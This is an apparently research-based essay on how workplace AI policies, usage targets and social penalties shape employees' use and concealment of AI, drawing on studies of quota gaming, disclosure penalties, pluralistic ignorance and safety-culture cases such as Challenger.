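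False alarms cannot explain the overall 9.1%. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when hardly anyone had used ChatGPT. It is less certain how much AI text the flagged articles contain. A second detector agreed with Pangram on only 78% of a sample of flagged articles, and the "mixed" label, which covers over 40% of them, could mean anything from a tidied paragraph to a mostly generated story. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram.

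The rate of flagged articles varied widely by owner, with rates above 15% at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media and below 1% at Hearst and Nash Holdings. Advance Publications used AI heavily for weather reports, and the detector flagged 81% of them. The rate was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Russell and colleagues suggest that the larger papers' editors are stricter, but owners' decisions about software and staffing or a lack of reporters at the smaller papers could also explain the difference.

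In summer 2025 the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion articles in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, but only 0.7% of the same newspapers' other articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors such as politicians, executives and scientists, who write outside the newsroom and its daily supervision. The rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%. This fits the idea that editors and colleagues restrain AI use more than published policies do, although professional columnists may also have less need of a chatbot.

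Russell and colleagues fact-checked 100 articles that the detector labelled fully AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human-written. They found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second. Any checks the newspapers required had not caught these errors before publication.

### Staff with and without a ChatGPT policy

*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work. Of these, 103 said their employer had rules on generative AI, and 121 said it had none or that they didn't know of any.

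Respondents judged 11 statements about how ChatGPT stores and processes data. They got 36% right on average, with "unsure" counting as wrong. People whose employers had a policy did slightly better but still averaged under 40%. The correlation between having a policy and knowing the answers was 0.15, so policies account for only about 2% of the variation in scores. Nine in ten respondents believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymise personal information, which it did not. This mistake matters in practice because the most common rule in employers' policies was that staff should remove identifying details themselves.

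People whose employer had a policy used ChatGPT for more kinds of task than people whose employer had none. This contradicts the idea that policies mainly restrict use, and it fits the Danish finding that staff use chatbots more when their employer encourages them. But employers whose staff already use ChatGPT for many kinds of task have more reason to write a policy, so wide use could lead to policies instead.

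Where there was no policy, people who worried more about privacy used ChatGPT less often and for fewer tasks. The researchers found no such link where there was a policy. They interpret this to mean that staff without guidance rely on their own judgement, while a policy makes their behaviour more uniform. If that is right, a written rule can change behaviour even if few people know its details, because anxious employees take it as permission to use ChatGPT.

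The evidence for this is thin. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, and with only about 100 people in each, a link could appear in one group but not the other by chance. They collected the data around the beginning of 2024, before many employers had bought business versions of ChatGPT. They also surveyed only people who used ChatGPT, so they missed anyone a policy had scared off, as vague guidelines did with cautious staff at MemberOrg, the British membership body.

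Nirschl and colleagues found little difference between policies that limited who could use ChatGPT and policies that limited how people could use it. The sample was too small to rule out moderate differences, so this is only tentative evidence that having a policy matters more than what it says. The survey also measured how often and for what purposes people used ChatGPT, but not what they pasted into it, which is what most of the policies were about.

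### A target of 200 queries a month

Some employers have ordered their staff to use more AI. The best evidence on the effects comes from Gong and colleagues' study of a Chinese medical-device company, because the researchers could read every query staff sent.

The company has about 9,000 workers. On 1 March 2025 it opened an internal AI assistant to all of its roughly 5,000 staff outside production. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of staff had tried it.

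On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered everyone to send at least 200 queries a month, or about ten every working day. Anyone who missed the target would get a warning the first time. After that the company would fine them 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

Many staff started using the assistant after the order. By the end of April 46% had tried it, and by the end of June 59.1% had. The company imposed the target on everyone at once, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have started anyway. About 41% had still never sent a query after three months under the target.

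Employees who used the assistant aimed for the target. In 12% of cases an active employee's monthly total was exactly 200 queries, and in 95% it was no more than 220. Staff also put off many of their queries until the end of the month. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few days for 7–8%. A greater need for technical documents is unlikely to explain such a sharp rise every month.

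The text of the queries confirms this. Gong and colleagues counted a query as low-quality if it was personal or off-task, or if it exactly repeated one the same employee had sent that month. An AI model judged relevance, and it agreed closely with human judges on a sample of 1,000 queries. The 31% of queries counted as low-quality may understate the padding, because the count missed reworded repeats and sensible questions to which the employee already knew the answer.

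### One memo and two rules

Branches complained that 200 queries a month took too much time. In July 2025 headquarters halved the target to 100 without first looking at what staff had been typing. It told the branches in a memo, not a formal notice.

Some local human resources offices treated the memo as a new binding rule, and others as a guideline that needed confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 applied the lower target immediately and eight more did so between August and December. The other 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year.

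Headquarters lowered the monthly target from 200 to 100 for the whole company, but staff followed whichever target their branch enforced. Where the local office had announced the change, monthly totals clustered at 100. Months later, many people in other branches were still stopping close to 200. The assistant's screen showed each employee's running total but not the target, so employees could not have learned of the change there.

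It is hard to say why some branches acted and others did not. A branch's size and earlier AI use did not predict when it would switch, and the two groups had similar staff. This resembles the Danish finding that similar firms had made quite different choices about encouraging chatbots. It is good evidence for the managerial view, except that the managers who mattered ranked well below the people with formal authority.

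The uneven rollout also allowed Gong and colleagues to measure what the lower target did, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that queries in a branch that switched fell from 120 a month to 80, while queries in a branch that had not yet switched fell from 110 to 100 over the same period, perhaps because of a holiday. The second branch shows what would have happened anyway, so the effect of switching is a fall of 30 and not 40. The researchers' version estimated this for all the branches and months together:

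Y = employee's usual level + month's common change + βL + error

Y is the number of queries an employee sent in a month, and L is 1 if the branch had switched to the lower target and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β measures the effect of the switch on Y.

The method works only if the branches would have followed similar trends without the switch. Gong and colleagues checked that their trends were similar in the months before each switch. They also shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times, and the resulting fake effects centred on zero.

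Lowering the target cut queries by about 29 per employee per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 26 of the 29. Useful queries fell by fewer than three, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Queries with the top score for relevance to the employee's job rose by 11 or 12 a month. Monthly sales rose by 7% among sales staff, the only group whose individual results the researchers could see.

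| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users' monthly totals that hit the target exactly | 12% | 11% |
| Monthly totals more than 10% above the target | 5% | 25% |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 31% | 18% |

The margin of error on useful queries runs from a loss of 14 a month to a gain of seven, so a meaningful loss is possible. The average combines two different responses. People who had hovered around 200 queries cut about 39 low-quality queries and 20 useful ones, while everyone else cut 13 low-quality queries and added 14 useful ones. Some of those 20 "useful" queries may have been better-disguised padding, but there isn't enough data to tell. The sales result comes from only eight branches, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 14%.

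The researchers could not tell why sales went up. Staff may have spent less time filling the quota, used the assistant better, or avoided an end-of-month rush that got in the way of selling. The total number of queries a salesperson sent, which the company used to decide fines, had no clear relation to sales. Useful queries were associated with higher sales and wasted ones with lower sales, so the two largely cancelled out.

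### Leaderboards at technology companies

Staff at American technology companies also inflated their AI use figures, in some cases without any threat of a fine. These companies measure AI use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Using as many as possible became known as "tokenmaxxing".

At Amazon, a leaderboard called Kirorank scored employees on their use of Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that some employees ran AI on trivial tasks to climb the rankings. Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several employees told the newspaper they thought managers were watching anyway. If those accounts are typical, employees' beliefs about their managers influenced their AI use more than the company's official statement did.

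HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* reports Amazon's statement that a group of employees built the leaderboard to raise awareness of AI, and that it was never "a formal or approved tool". An employee also built Meta's ranking, Claudeonomics, which covered about 85,000 workers who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Roytburg reports that the ranking came down after press coverage.

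Both rankings appeared in companies whose managers were already pushing AI. Amazon had a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and Meta's chief technology officer publicly praised an engineer who spent as much on tokens as he earned. Employees created the rankings and competed for status among colleagues, as the work-group view would predict, but they probably made a game out of something they knew their bosses wanted.

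Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Token counts may have been a fair sign of who was learning to use AI until people started competing to raise them.

Managers changed their minds when they saw the bills. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), an Associated Press report from July, quotes a Bain & Company consultant who said that token costs at large clients had been doubling almost every other month. *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month* (Landymore, 2026) describes one employee's spending over 28 days before Microsoft cracked down. By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their employees' use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike a target, a cap can be enforced by software that cuts people off when they reach it, but this could stop useful work as easily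 as waste.

Amazon shut down Kirorank, its internal AI leaderboard, in May. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that a senior vice president asked staff not to use AI just for the sake of it. The company now also tracks how regularly engineers use AI to write useful code, which is harder to inflate.

In October Amazon published new guidance for its engineers that calls token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. Under the guidance, engineers who find that AI does not help with their work should document why and tell their manager. But Amazon also says that the counts correlate well with results, and it encourages managers to look closely at the heaviest and lightest users on their teams, so engineers may reasonably conclude that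 the counts still matter. The Chinese company's sales figures are also a reason to doubt the correlation, at least where people know that someone is counting.

These press accounts often rely on unnamed employees, and they do not show how many people inflated their numbers. They are useful mainly because they match the Chinese study, which was able to measure this in a different country and under a different kind of pressure.

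### Which rules moved which behaviour

Usage targets quickly produced large increases in the kinds of use they measured. They probably also got people to try AI who would otherwise have waited. Beyond that, the extra use was often worthless, and in the one careful study, easing the pressure to use AI improved the work.

Disclosure rules changed behavior very little. People are expected to report AI use that nobody else can easily see, and there is usually no penalty for not reporting it. Employers' policies may lead people to use AI for more kinds of tasks and make cautious people less cautious, but the evidence is one small survey, and the result could instead reflect the kind of employer that writes a policy.

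None of these studies directly measured whether a written rule stopped staff from entering confidential data or made them check AI output more carefully, which are the two main purposes of most policies. The newspaper errors and the privacy quiz suggest that staff could be much more careful about both.

The managerial view fits the evidence on targets best, although local managers can unintentionally override distant ones. The disclosure evidence fits the view that policies are for outsiders, but it also fits the simpler explanation that unenforceable rules fail whoever they are for. Companies set targets for queries and tokens because the software could easily provide those numbers, so the tools mattered too. The work-group view has hardly been tested here, since none of the researchers recorded what colleagues expected of each other.

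Better data could settle much of this, and some of it would be easy to collect:

- Journals could publish the dates of their AI policies. Researchers could then compare each journal before and after, with journals that had not yet acted as the comparison, as Gong and colleagues did with branches.
- A company with many offices could introduce a policy on client data in a random order and scan samples of prompts for client names before and after. It would also need to track visits to public chatbots, because staff might respond by moving to personal accounts.
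- An employer could plant known errors in AI drafts and count how many survive review in teams with and without a checking rule.
- Researchers could ask team members privately what they do with AI and what they think their colleagues expect. Without both answers, it is impossible to tell a shared norm from a habit that each person thinks is theirs alone.

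## Why people hide their use of AI and what that does to shared norms

People can form a norm only around conduct they can see, because they cannot approve or disapprove of something they do not notice. Much AI use goes unseen. Almost none of the journal papers that He and Bu examined disclosed AI writing, and in a survey that Axios cites, one in three office workers who used generative AI kept it secret.

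Some people stay quiet about using AI mainly because nobody asks, rather than out of fear. A software engineer told Xia and colleagues that nobody at his workplace cared how a job got done. A data analyst who supports clinicians said that her colleagues just want the answer and never ask how she found it. Other people have a reason to hide their use. If the tool is unapproved, telling a manager means admitting to breaking the rules. Even if the tool is allowed, colleagues may think less of the person who used it. Several experiments have measured the size of this effect.

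### What people lose by disclosing

*People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, published in 2025 by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University. In one, 497 people imagined using either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, more replaceable and less competent, and were less willing to say which tool they had used.

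Their fear was justified. When another 1,215 people rated imaginary employees who had received help from AI, a coworker or nobody, they judged the AI users lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the others, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

The Duke researchers also ran a hiring experiment. First, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on how well their candidate performed. Those who did not use AI tended to pick non-users, while frequent users were more likely to pick daily users. In the remaining experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. Participants were judging strangers from a short description, and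 Reif thinks the effect may be weaker between people who already know each other.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises 13 experiments on trust by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the output did not help. In their paper, *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann report that people who used AI were trusted less whether they disclosed it voluntarily or because they had to, and less still if someone else exposed them.

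An employee who has used AI can therefore accept a sure loss by disclosing it or risk a larger one by hiding it. If disclosure brings a loss D, and exposure brings a loss E with probability q, an employee who cares only about reputation will conceal AI use whenever qE < D. When the loss from exposure is twice the loss from disclosure, that employee will conceal AI use as long as the chance of exposure is below one half.

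### Managers who knew and managers who did not

Managers at the consulting firm that Yang and colleagues studied had almost no chance of spotting AI use by reading the work. The researchers enrolled 130 mid-level managers from the firm's legal, audit and advisory practices, and 92 completed the experiment. Two master's students with consulting experience, acting as junior analysts, wrote four research briefs for potential clients without AI, then revised each one with ChatGPT 3.5. Every manager read both versions of one or two briefs. The 43 managers in one classroom knew which version ChatGPT had helped with, while the 49 in another did not.

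| | Managers who did not know | Managers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rating of the ChatGPT version, compared with the original (seven-point scale) | 0.39 points higher | 0.17 points higher, too little to distinguish from zero |
| Estimated hours of work on the ChatGPT version, compared with the original | No clear difference | Roughly a quarter fewer |
| Believed the analysts had used ChatGPT for the ChatGPT version | 78% | 84% |
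| Believed the analysts had used ChatGPT for the original | 73% | 44% |

The fall in estimated hours is the best-supported result. The analysts had spent longer on the ChatGPT version, since they built it on top of the original, but managers who knew ChatGPT had been used estimated fewer hours. This matters in a firm that sells its consultants' time, because a manager who thinks briefs are quick to write will probably ask for more of them.

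The evidence on quality is weaker. The difference between the two classrooms could be due to chance, and the ChatGPT version was always a second draft, so some of its higher rating may reflect the extra work. The model is also long out of date, though newer ones probably haven't made AI help easier to spot.

Avoiding AI did not fully protect analysts from suspicion either. Managers in the second classroom suspected ChatGPT in most of the briefs written without it. Even when the researchers told them that ChatGPT had not been used, 44% still thought the analysts had used it.

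Disclosure helped the managers. When ChatGPT use was not disclosed, those who worried most about false information and leaks strongly opposed letting analysts use it, but equally worried managers had no clear preference for a ban when it was disclosed. A disclosure rule would benefit the firm, but the analysts would be worse off.

People also change how they work when they expect others to see their AI use. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. A human resources evaluator would help choose which workers to invite back at double the pay. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator would see only their accuracy, but in 26.2% when the evaluator would also see how often they had switched. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The workers gave up correct answers to look less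 dependent on AI, although they knew the evaluator had instructions to judge only expected accuracy.

Their worry was reasonable. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate each other, they penalised three extra AI recommendations slightly more than one wrong answer.

### A team that is wrong about itself

Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, trace the loss of trust to three impressions: that using AI is unusual, that the user is less committed to the job, and that the work is less authentically theirs. Hiding AI use could sustain the first impression, because people judge what is usual by what they see.

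The result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most others hold another. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller studied it among Princeton undergraduates in 1993. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises one of their surveys, in which 132 students rated how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On average, they rated the average student as more comfortable than themselves, so they could not all have been right.

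In an office of ten people who write grant applications, eight might draft with a chatbot and think this is fine as long as someone checks the facts, while the other two never use it and disapprove. If nobody talks about it, each of the eight could believe that only two colleagues use AI.

Suppose that AI users who tell their team about it lose one point of reputation for each colleague who disapproves, and that non-users disapprove but other users do not. Telling the team is also worth four points, because colleagues could then swap prompts and warn each other about mistakes.

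| | What each user believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues who use AI | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Colleagues who would disapprove | 7 | 2 |
| Gain from telling, minus the cost | 4 − 7 = −3 | 4 − 2 = +2 |
| Better choice | Keep quiet | Tell the team |

The team's apparent norm is that people write their own drafts. It works like a real norm because members expect each other to follow it and fear disapproval if they don't. In practice, though, the rule is to draft with AI, remove the traces and say nothing. A newcomer would learn the apparent norm in the first week but might never hear about the actual rule.

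The mistake persists because everyone misreads everyone else's silence. Suppose a member starts out thinking that a colleague is 50% likely to use AI, and assumes that three in four users would mention it sooner or later. After months of silence, the estimate falls to 20%:

(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2

Suppose an employee starts by assuming that each of nine colleagues has a 50% chance of using AI, then lowers that estimate because none of them mentions it, and concludes that about two are users. In this office users never mention it, so their silence isn't evidence either way and the estimate should have stayed at 50%. Each user knows that they keep quiet out of caution but assumes that others are quiet because they have nothing to hide.

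If only two people in a group disapprove of using AI, their occasional jokes about robots can help preserve the norm against it, especially if the users laugh along. Somebody has to speak up first, and each of the others will follow only after enough people have done so, a number that varies from person to person.

Real offices show parts of this pattern. A marketing coordinator told Xia and colleagues that her coworkers might worry about whether AI was accurate or ethical, but she had never met anyone who said so. A data analyst in the same study assumed that only junior staff like him used AI, and was surprised to learn that his boss did too. Participants in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) also underestimated how many Americans use chatbots to write messages, and thought their friends and close colleagues were even less likely to do so.

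In *Underreporting of AI use*, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. The students reported about 30 percentage points less use for themselves than for their peers, according to KQED. They may have understated their own use, overestimated their peers' use, or both.

This result does not rule out pluralistic ignorance, because people who know that their colleagues use AI can still misjudge what those colleagues think of it. The cybersecurity engineer who believed that everyone at her workplace used AI still kept quiet about it. In an office like hers, everyone might know that the others use AI but wrongly expect them to disapprove of anyone who admits it.

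### Errors and good methods stay private

Suppose the chatbot in the grant office sometimes gives last year's funding limits, and each of the eight users has a one-in-five chance of missing the error the first time they see it. If they don't warn each other, the office can expect 1.6 bad applications (8 × 0.2). If they see it one after another and the first to notice warns the rest, the office can expect about 0.25 (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 and so on).

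The social penalty for using AI may also discourage employees from sharing methods that work, as Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) noted in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a poster on an early version of their experiments. Employees who admit to using AI may also get less help from colleagues, since *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* found that coworkers judge people who work with AI negatively and help them less.

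Enthusiasm for AI can silence people too. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) describes a lecturer who was unwilling to tell colleagues "in love with AI" about an AI trial that had gone badly. People hide failures from enthusiastic colleagues and successes from sceptical ones, so both groups get a biased sample of what AI can do.

Each of the eight grant writers may learn to use AI carefully in private, and some of their habits may be better than anything the team would have agreed on. But colleagues cannot correct bad habits they don't see, and the team loses the good ones when people change jobs.

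### Rules for a workplace that does not exist

Managers who cannot see how much their employees use AI have to guess. Axios cites McKinsey research in which employees used generative AI for much more of their work than their leaders thought. Senior people's own experience may be a poor guide to how much others use AI. *Generative AI across the Corporate Hierarchy* (Hornstein, Born and colleagues, 2025) found that high-level employees were more excited about AI than those below them and reported stronger norms in favour of it, but did not use it more.

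If the head of the grant office shared the team's belief that two or three people use AI, she might reasonably decide that training can wait. She might also require staff to ask permission before trying a chatbot. The eight people who already use one could obey only by stopping or by admitting to a year of unapproved use. She would set deadlines based on how long applications now take, without knowing that those times depend on a tool she has just restricted. If the rule made people stop using it, the office would start missing its deadlines.

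Yang and colleagues argue that managers who don't know analysts used ChatGPT may overestimate how long the work took and pass misleading costs on to partners and clients.

A manager who overestimates AI use would write different bad rules. If she assumes that everyone drafts with a chatbot, she might shorten every deadline, which could push people who still write without one into using it untrained. The students' answers suggest that this mistake is also possible, so managers cannot correct for secrecy just by assuming that real use is higher than it looks.

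### Workplaces where AI use is already open

The strongest evidence that the penalty can disappear comes from software engineers. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology firm to rate identical code. Those who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. But nearly all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. They marked authors down by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among reviewers who had adopted it. Only 41% of the firm's engineers had done so.

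*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. A note with each piece gave the author's job level and said whether AI had assisted. The researchers assigned both labels at random.

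The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.13 lower to 0.06 higher. A penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company would have been about 0.28 on this scale. The engineers paid attention to at least some of the labels, since they rated junior authors 0.18 lower than senior ones for the same code. Butler and colleagues did not ask the engineers whether they had seen the AI note, so some may have missed it. At least a few noticed it, since AI came up in 28 of 238 written comments on code with the AI label, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest.

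Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so it is hardly a typical employer. Familiarity with AI also does not always remove the penalty for disclosing its use. Schilke and Reimann found that people with favourable attitudes to technology still penalised disclosure, though less than others did. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated fictitious advertisements for family doctors. They saw doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and the effect was stronger among younger participants.

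These findings may differ because engineers at Microsoft were judging colleagues who did the same work with the same tools, while patients were judging someone they depend on. People could therefore be open with colleagues about their AI use but hide it from clients. Some respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* already made that distinction.

There is less evidence that colleagues now look down on people who do not use AI. In the Duke experiment, frequent users were more likely to choose daily users when hiring, which would put non-users at a disadvantage in a firm with many frequent users. But at Microsoft, engineers did not rate colleagues lower for having used no AI. Most of the known pressure on non-users comes from managers, through quotas like the Chinese medical-device company's or Amazon's attention to its lightest users. Quotas can also lead to concealment, since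 employees who sent pointless queries to meet one were hiding how little they needed the tool.

Software may make some of this secrecy impossible. Some coding agents credit themselves in each saved change by default, and a shared AI workspace can show colleagues each other's prompts. But these records help a team form norms only if the team can read them. A log that only administrators can open lets management see what staff do, but not colleagues. Records can also discourage people from using AI, as they did among Almog's freelancers, or push them to use it elsewhere, such as through a personal account on a phone.

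### How to tell which trend is winning

Surveys that ask people about their own AI use will not settle the question. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% of participants did when they had the chance. Four other kinds of evidence would be more useful:

- Researchers could repeat the Microsoft experiment every year in the same firms, including law firms and hospitals, and ask reviewers afterwards which label they saw. If openness is winning, the penalty for AI should shrink as more reviewers use it. If the pressure has reversed, authors who used no AI should start to score lower.
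- Employers with reliable logs could compare recorded AI use with what staff tell their colleagues. More use with no more disclosure would mean that concealment is growing.
- A private survey of a team would reveal pluralistic ignorance if most members accepted a particular use of AI but guessed that few others did. The gap should close as people start to talk.
- When an employer introduces a shared workspace, researchers could track traffic to personal chatbot accounts at the same time. If personal use falls as shared use rises, people are moving into the open. If it rises, the workspace is recording only the uses that people are happy to show.

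## Whether unplanned norms become unsafe

An unplanned habit can become safer with practice if people notice what goes wrong and adjust, or more dangerous if they relax because nothing has gone wrong. Accident researchers have documented both outcomes, mostly in work done long before chatbots existed.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

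The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a book first published in 1996, called the process behind this decision the normalisation of deviance. It is the step-by-step process by which a departure from a safety rule comes to count as acceptable. Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. But according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the records showed her that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it. The O-rings went through the same steps again and again:

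1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as erosion on a ring that should have had none.
2. NASA formally acknowledged the danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence, including how much damage a ring could survive.
4. NASA formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back.

In each round, engineers compared the new damage with what they had accepted the last time and stopped comparing it with the original standard of no erosion. Suppose they accept one millimetre of erosion because a ring survived it. When two millimetres appear, they ask whether two is much worse than one. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* describes how a backup ring held each time, and how NASA waived its requirements for the rings instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint.

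Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why no single warning about the shuttle looked serious. Some warnings were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Others seemed too unusual to happen again. Still others came so often that engineers took them as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. This was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 38% of the time (0.96²⁴).

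The same arithmetic applies to the employee in the earlier example, who skips checking AI drafts and hears about a serious error in only one of every 200 drafts (1/20 × 1/10). After 100 unchecked drafts, the employee has sent out about five serious errors but has a 61% chance of having heard about none of them (0.995¹⁰⁰), in which case skipping the check seems to have worked every time.

Vaughan also blamed NASA's organisation. The agency stopped flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule left no time for a thorough analysis of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior officials relied on the project groups for engineering information, so they ratified the groups' conclusions in the formal review before each flight. Vaughan called this structural secrecy. Everyone knew about the O-ring problem, but the people responsible for oversight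 could not see how serious it was.

Many people also hide their AI use at work, which is ordinary secrecy. But structural secrecy could remain even if everyone were open about their use, because a director who hears that "a person reviews every draft" still doesn't know how carefully that person reads.

After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers involved and started tracking every anomaly, but its safety offices still got their money from the programmes they oversaw. Foam had been coming off shuttles for years. In 2003 a piece struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on re-entry. A few days after the accident, the programme manager held up a similar piece, said, "We were comfortable with it," and doubted that foam was the cause.

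### Practical drift between groups

In Vaughan's account, one organisation gradually loosened one standard. Scott Snook, an organisational scholar and former US Army officer, described a different route to disaster in *Friendly Fire* (2000). On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighter pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters, although a US radar aircraft was controlling the flights. All 26 people on board the helicopters died (New World Encyclopedia, *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*).

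Snook's explanation was practical drift, in which what people do slowly departs from the written procedure. Planners write rules for a whole operation, assuming that its units will depend on each other. Day to day, the units mostly work separately, so the shared rules seem cumbersome and each unit sensibly adapts them to its own job. Each unit still assumes that the others follow the original rules, which causes no trouble until a situation forces them to rely on each other.

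In Iraq, the rules required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered. Army helicopters routinely went in earlier and used a different radio frequency from the fighters. The day's flight order had no details of the helicopters' flight. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the controller therefore did not tell the fighter pilots about it, and they did not know that friendly helicopters were there.

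A lawsuit against the insurer State Farm shows how this could happen with AI. A lawyer at one firm used several AI tools to write an outline, and lawyers at a second firm built it into a brief without checking it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. The firms together had to pay $31,100, according to *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a list of US cases from the legal software company Vaquill. The second firm could reasonably have assumed that the first had checked its own research. It is unclear whether the two had worked this way before, so the case resembles the end of Snook's process but does not show the drift leading up to it.

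### When informal practice is safer than the manual

Other researchers tried to explain why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck. They called organisations like this high-reliability organisations.

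The crews had thick manuals but learned much of the job from each other. In busy periods, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing without asking a superior. La Porte and Paula Consolini found something similar in air traffic control. When one controller's traffic got heavy, colleagues gathered behind the screen to help look for conflicts, and supervisors deferred to the controller.

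These habits worked partly because people could admit mistakes. On the carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched, and the next day they held a ceremony to commend him. In civil aviation, US pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

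Staff see a chatbot's mistakes before managers or policy writers do, so their habits could contain useful knowledge that no manual has. The same was true of the forbidden consultations among Blau's federal agents.

The Berkeley group's findings may not generalise far, because it chose organisations that were already succeeding, and navies spend heavily on training and spare capacity. The crews' informal practice also supplemented a detailed manual. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, in a system that had looked highly reliable from outside.

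### Which conditions AI use meets

The carriers differ from NASA's shuttle programme and the operation in Iraq mainly in that deck crews see the result of an action quickly, can report an error easily, and do most of their work within one group. AI use varies a great deal in all three respects.

| | When people learn of an error | Cost of reporting it | Who depends on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
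| Carrier deck | Within seconds or minutes | Low, and sometimes a commendation | One crew |
| Shuttle O-rings | After the flight, often ambiguously | Engineers needed strong data to win a delay | A contractor and four levels of NASA review |
| Code written with AI | Often within minutes, when tests fail | Low where colleagues also use AI | Often one team, later its users |
| Reports drafted with AI | Weeks later, or never | The author may have to admit using AI | Clients, courts and other departments |
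| Client data pasted into a public chatbot | Usually never | The employee admits a breach | The client, who may not know |

Software teams therefore have the best chance of developing safe habits without a plan. Even their feedback is incomplete, because a test finds only the kind of fault it was written to find. The last two rows are closer to the O-rings, except that NASA's engineers could recover the boosters and inspect the damage, while a pasted spreadsheet leaves no such evidence.

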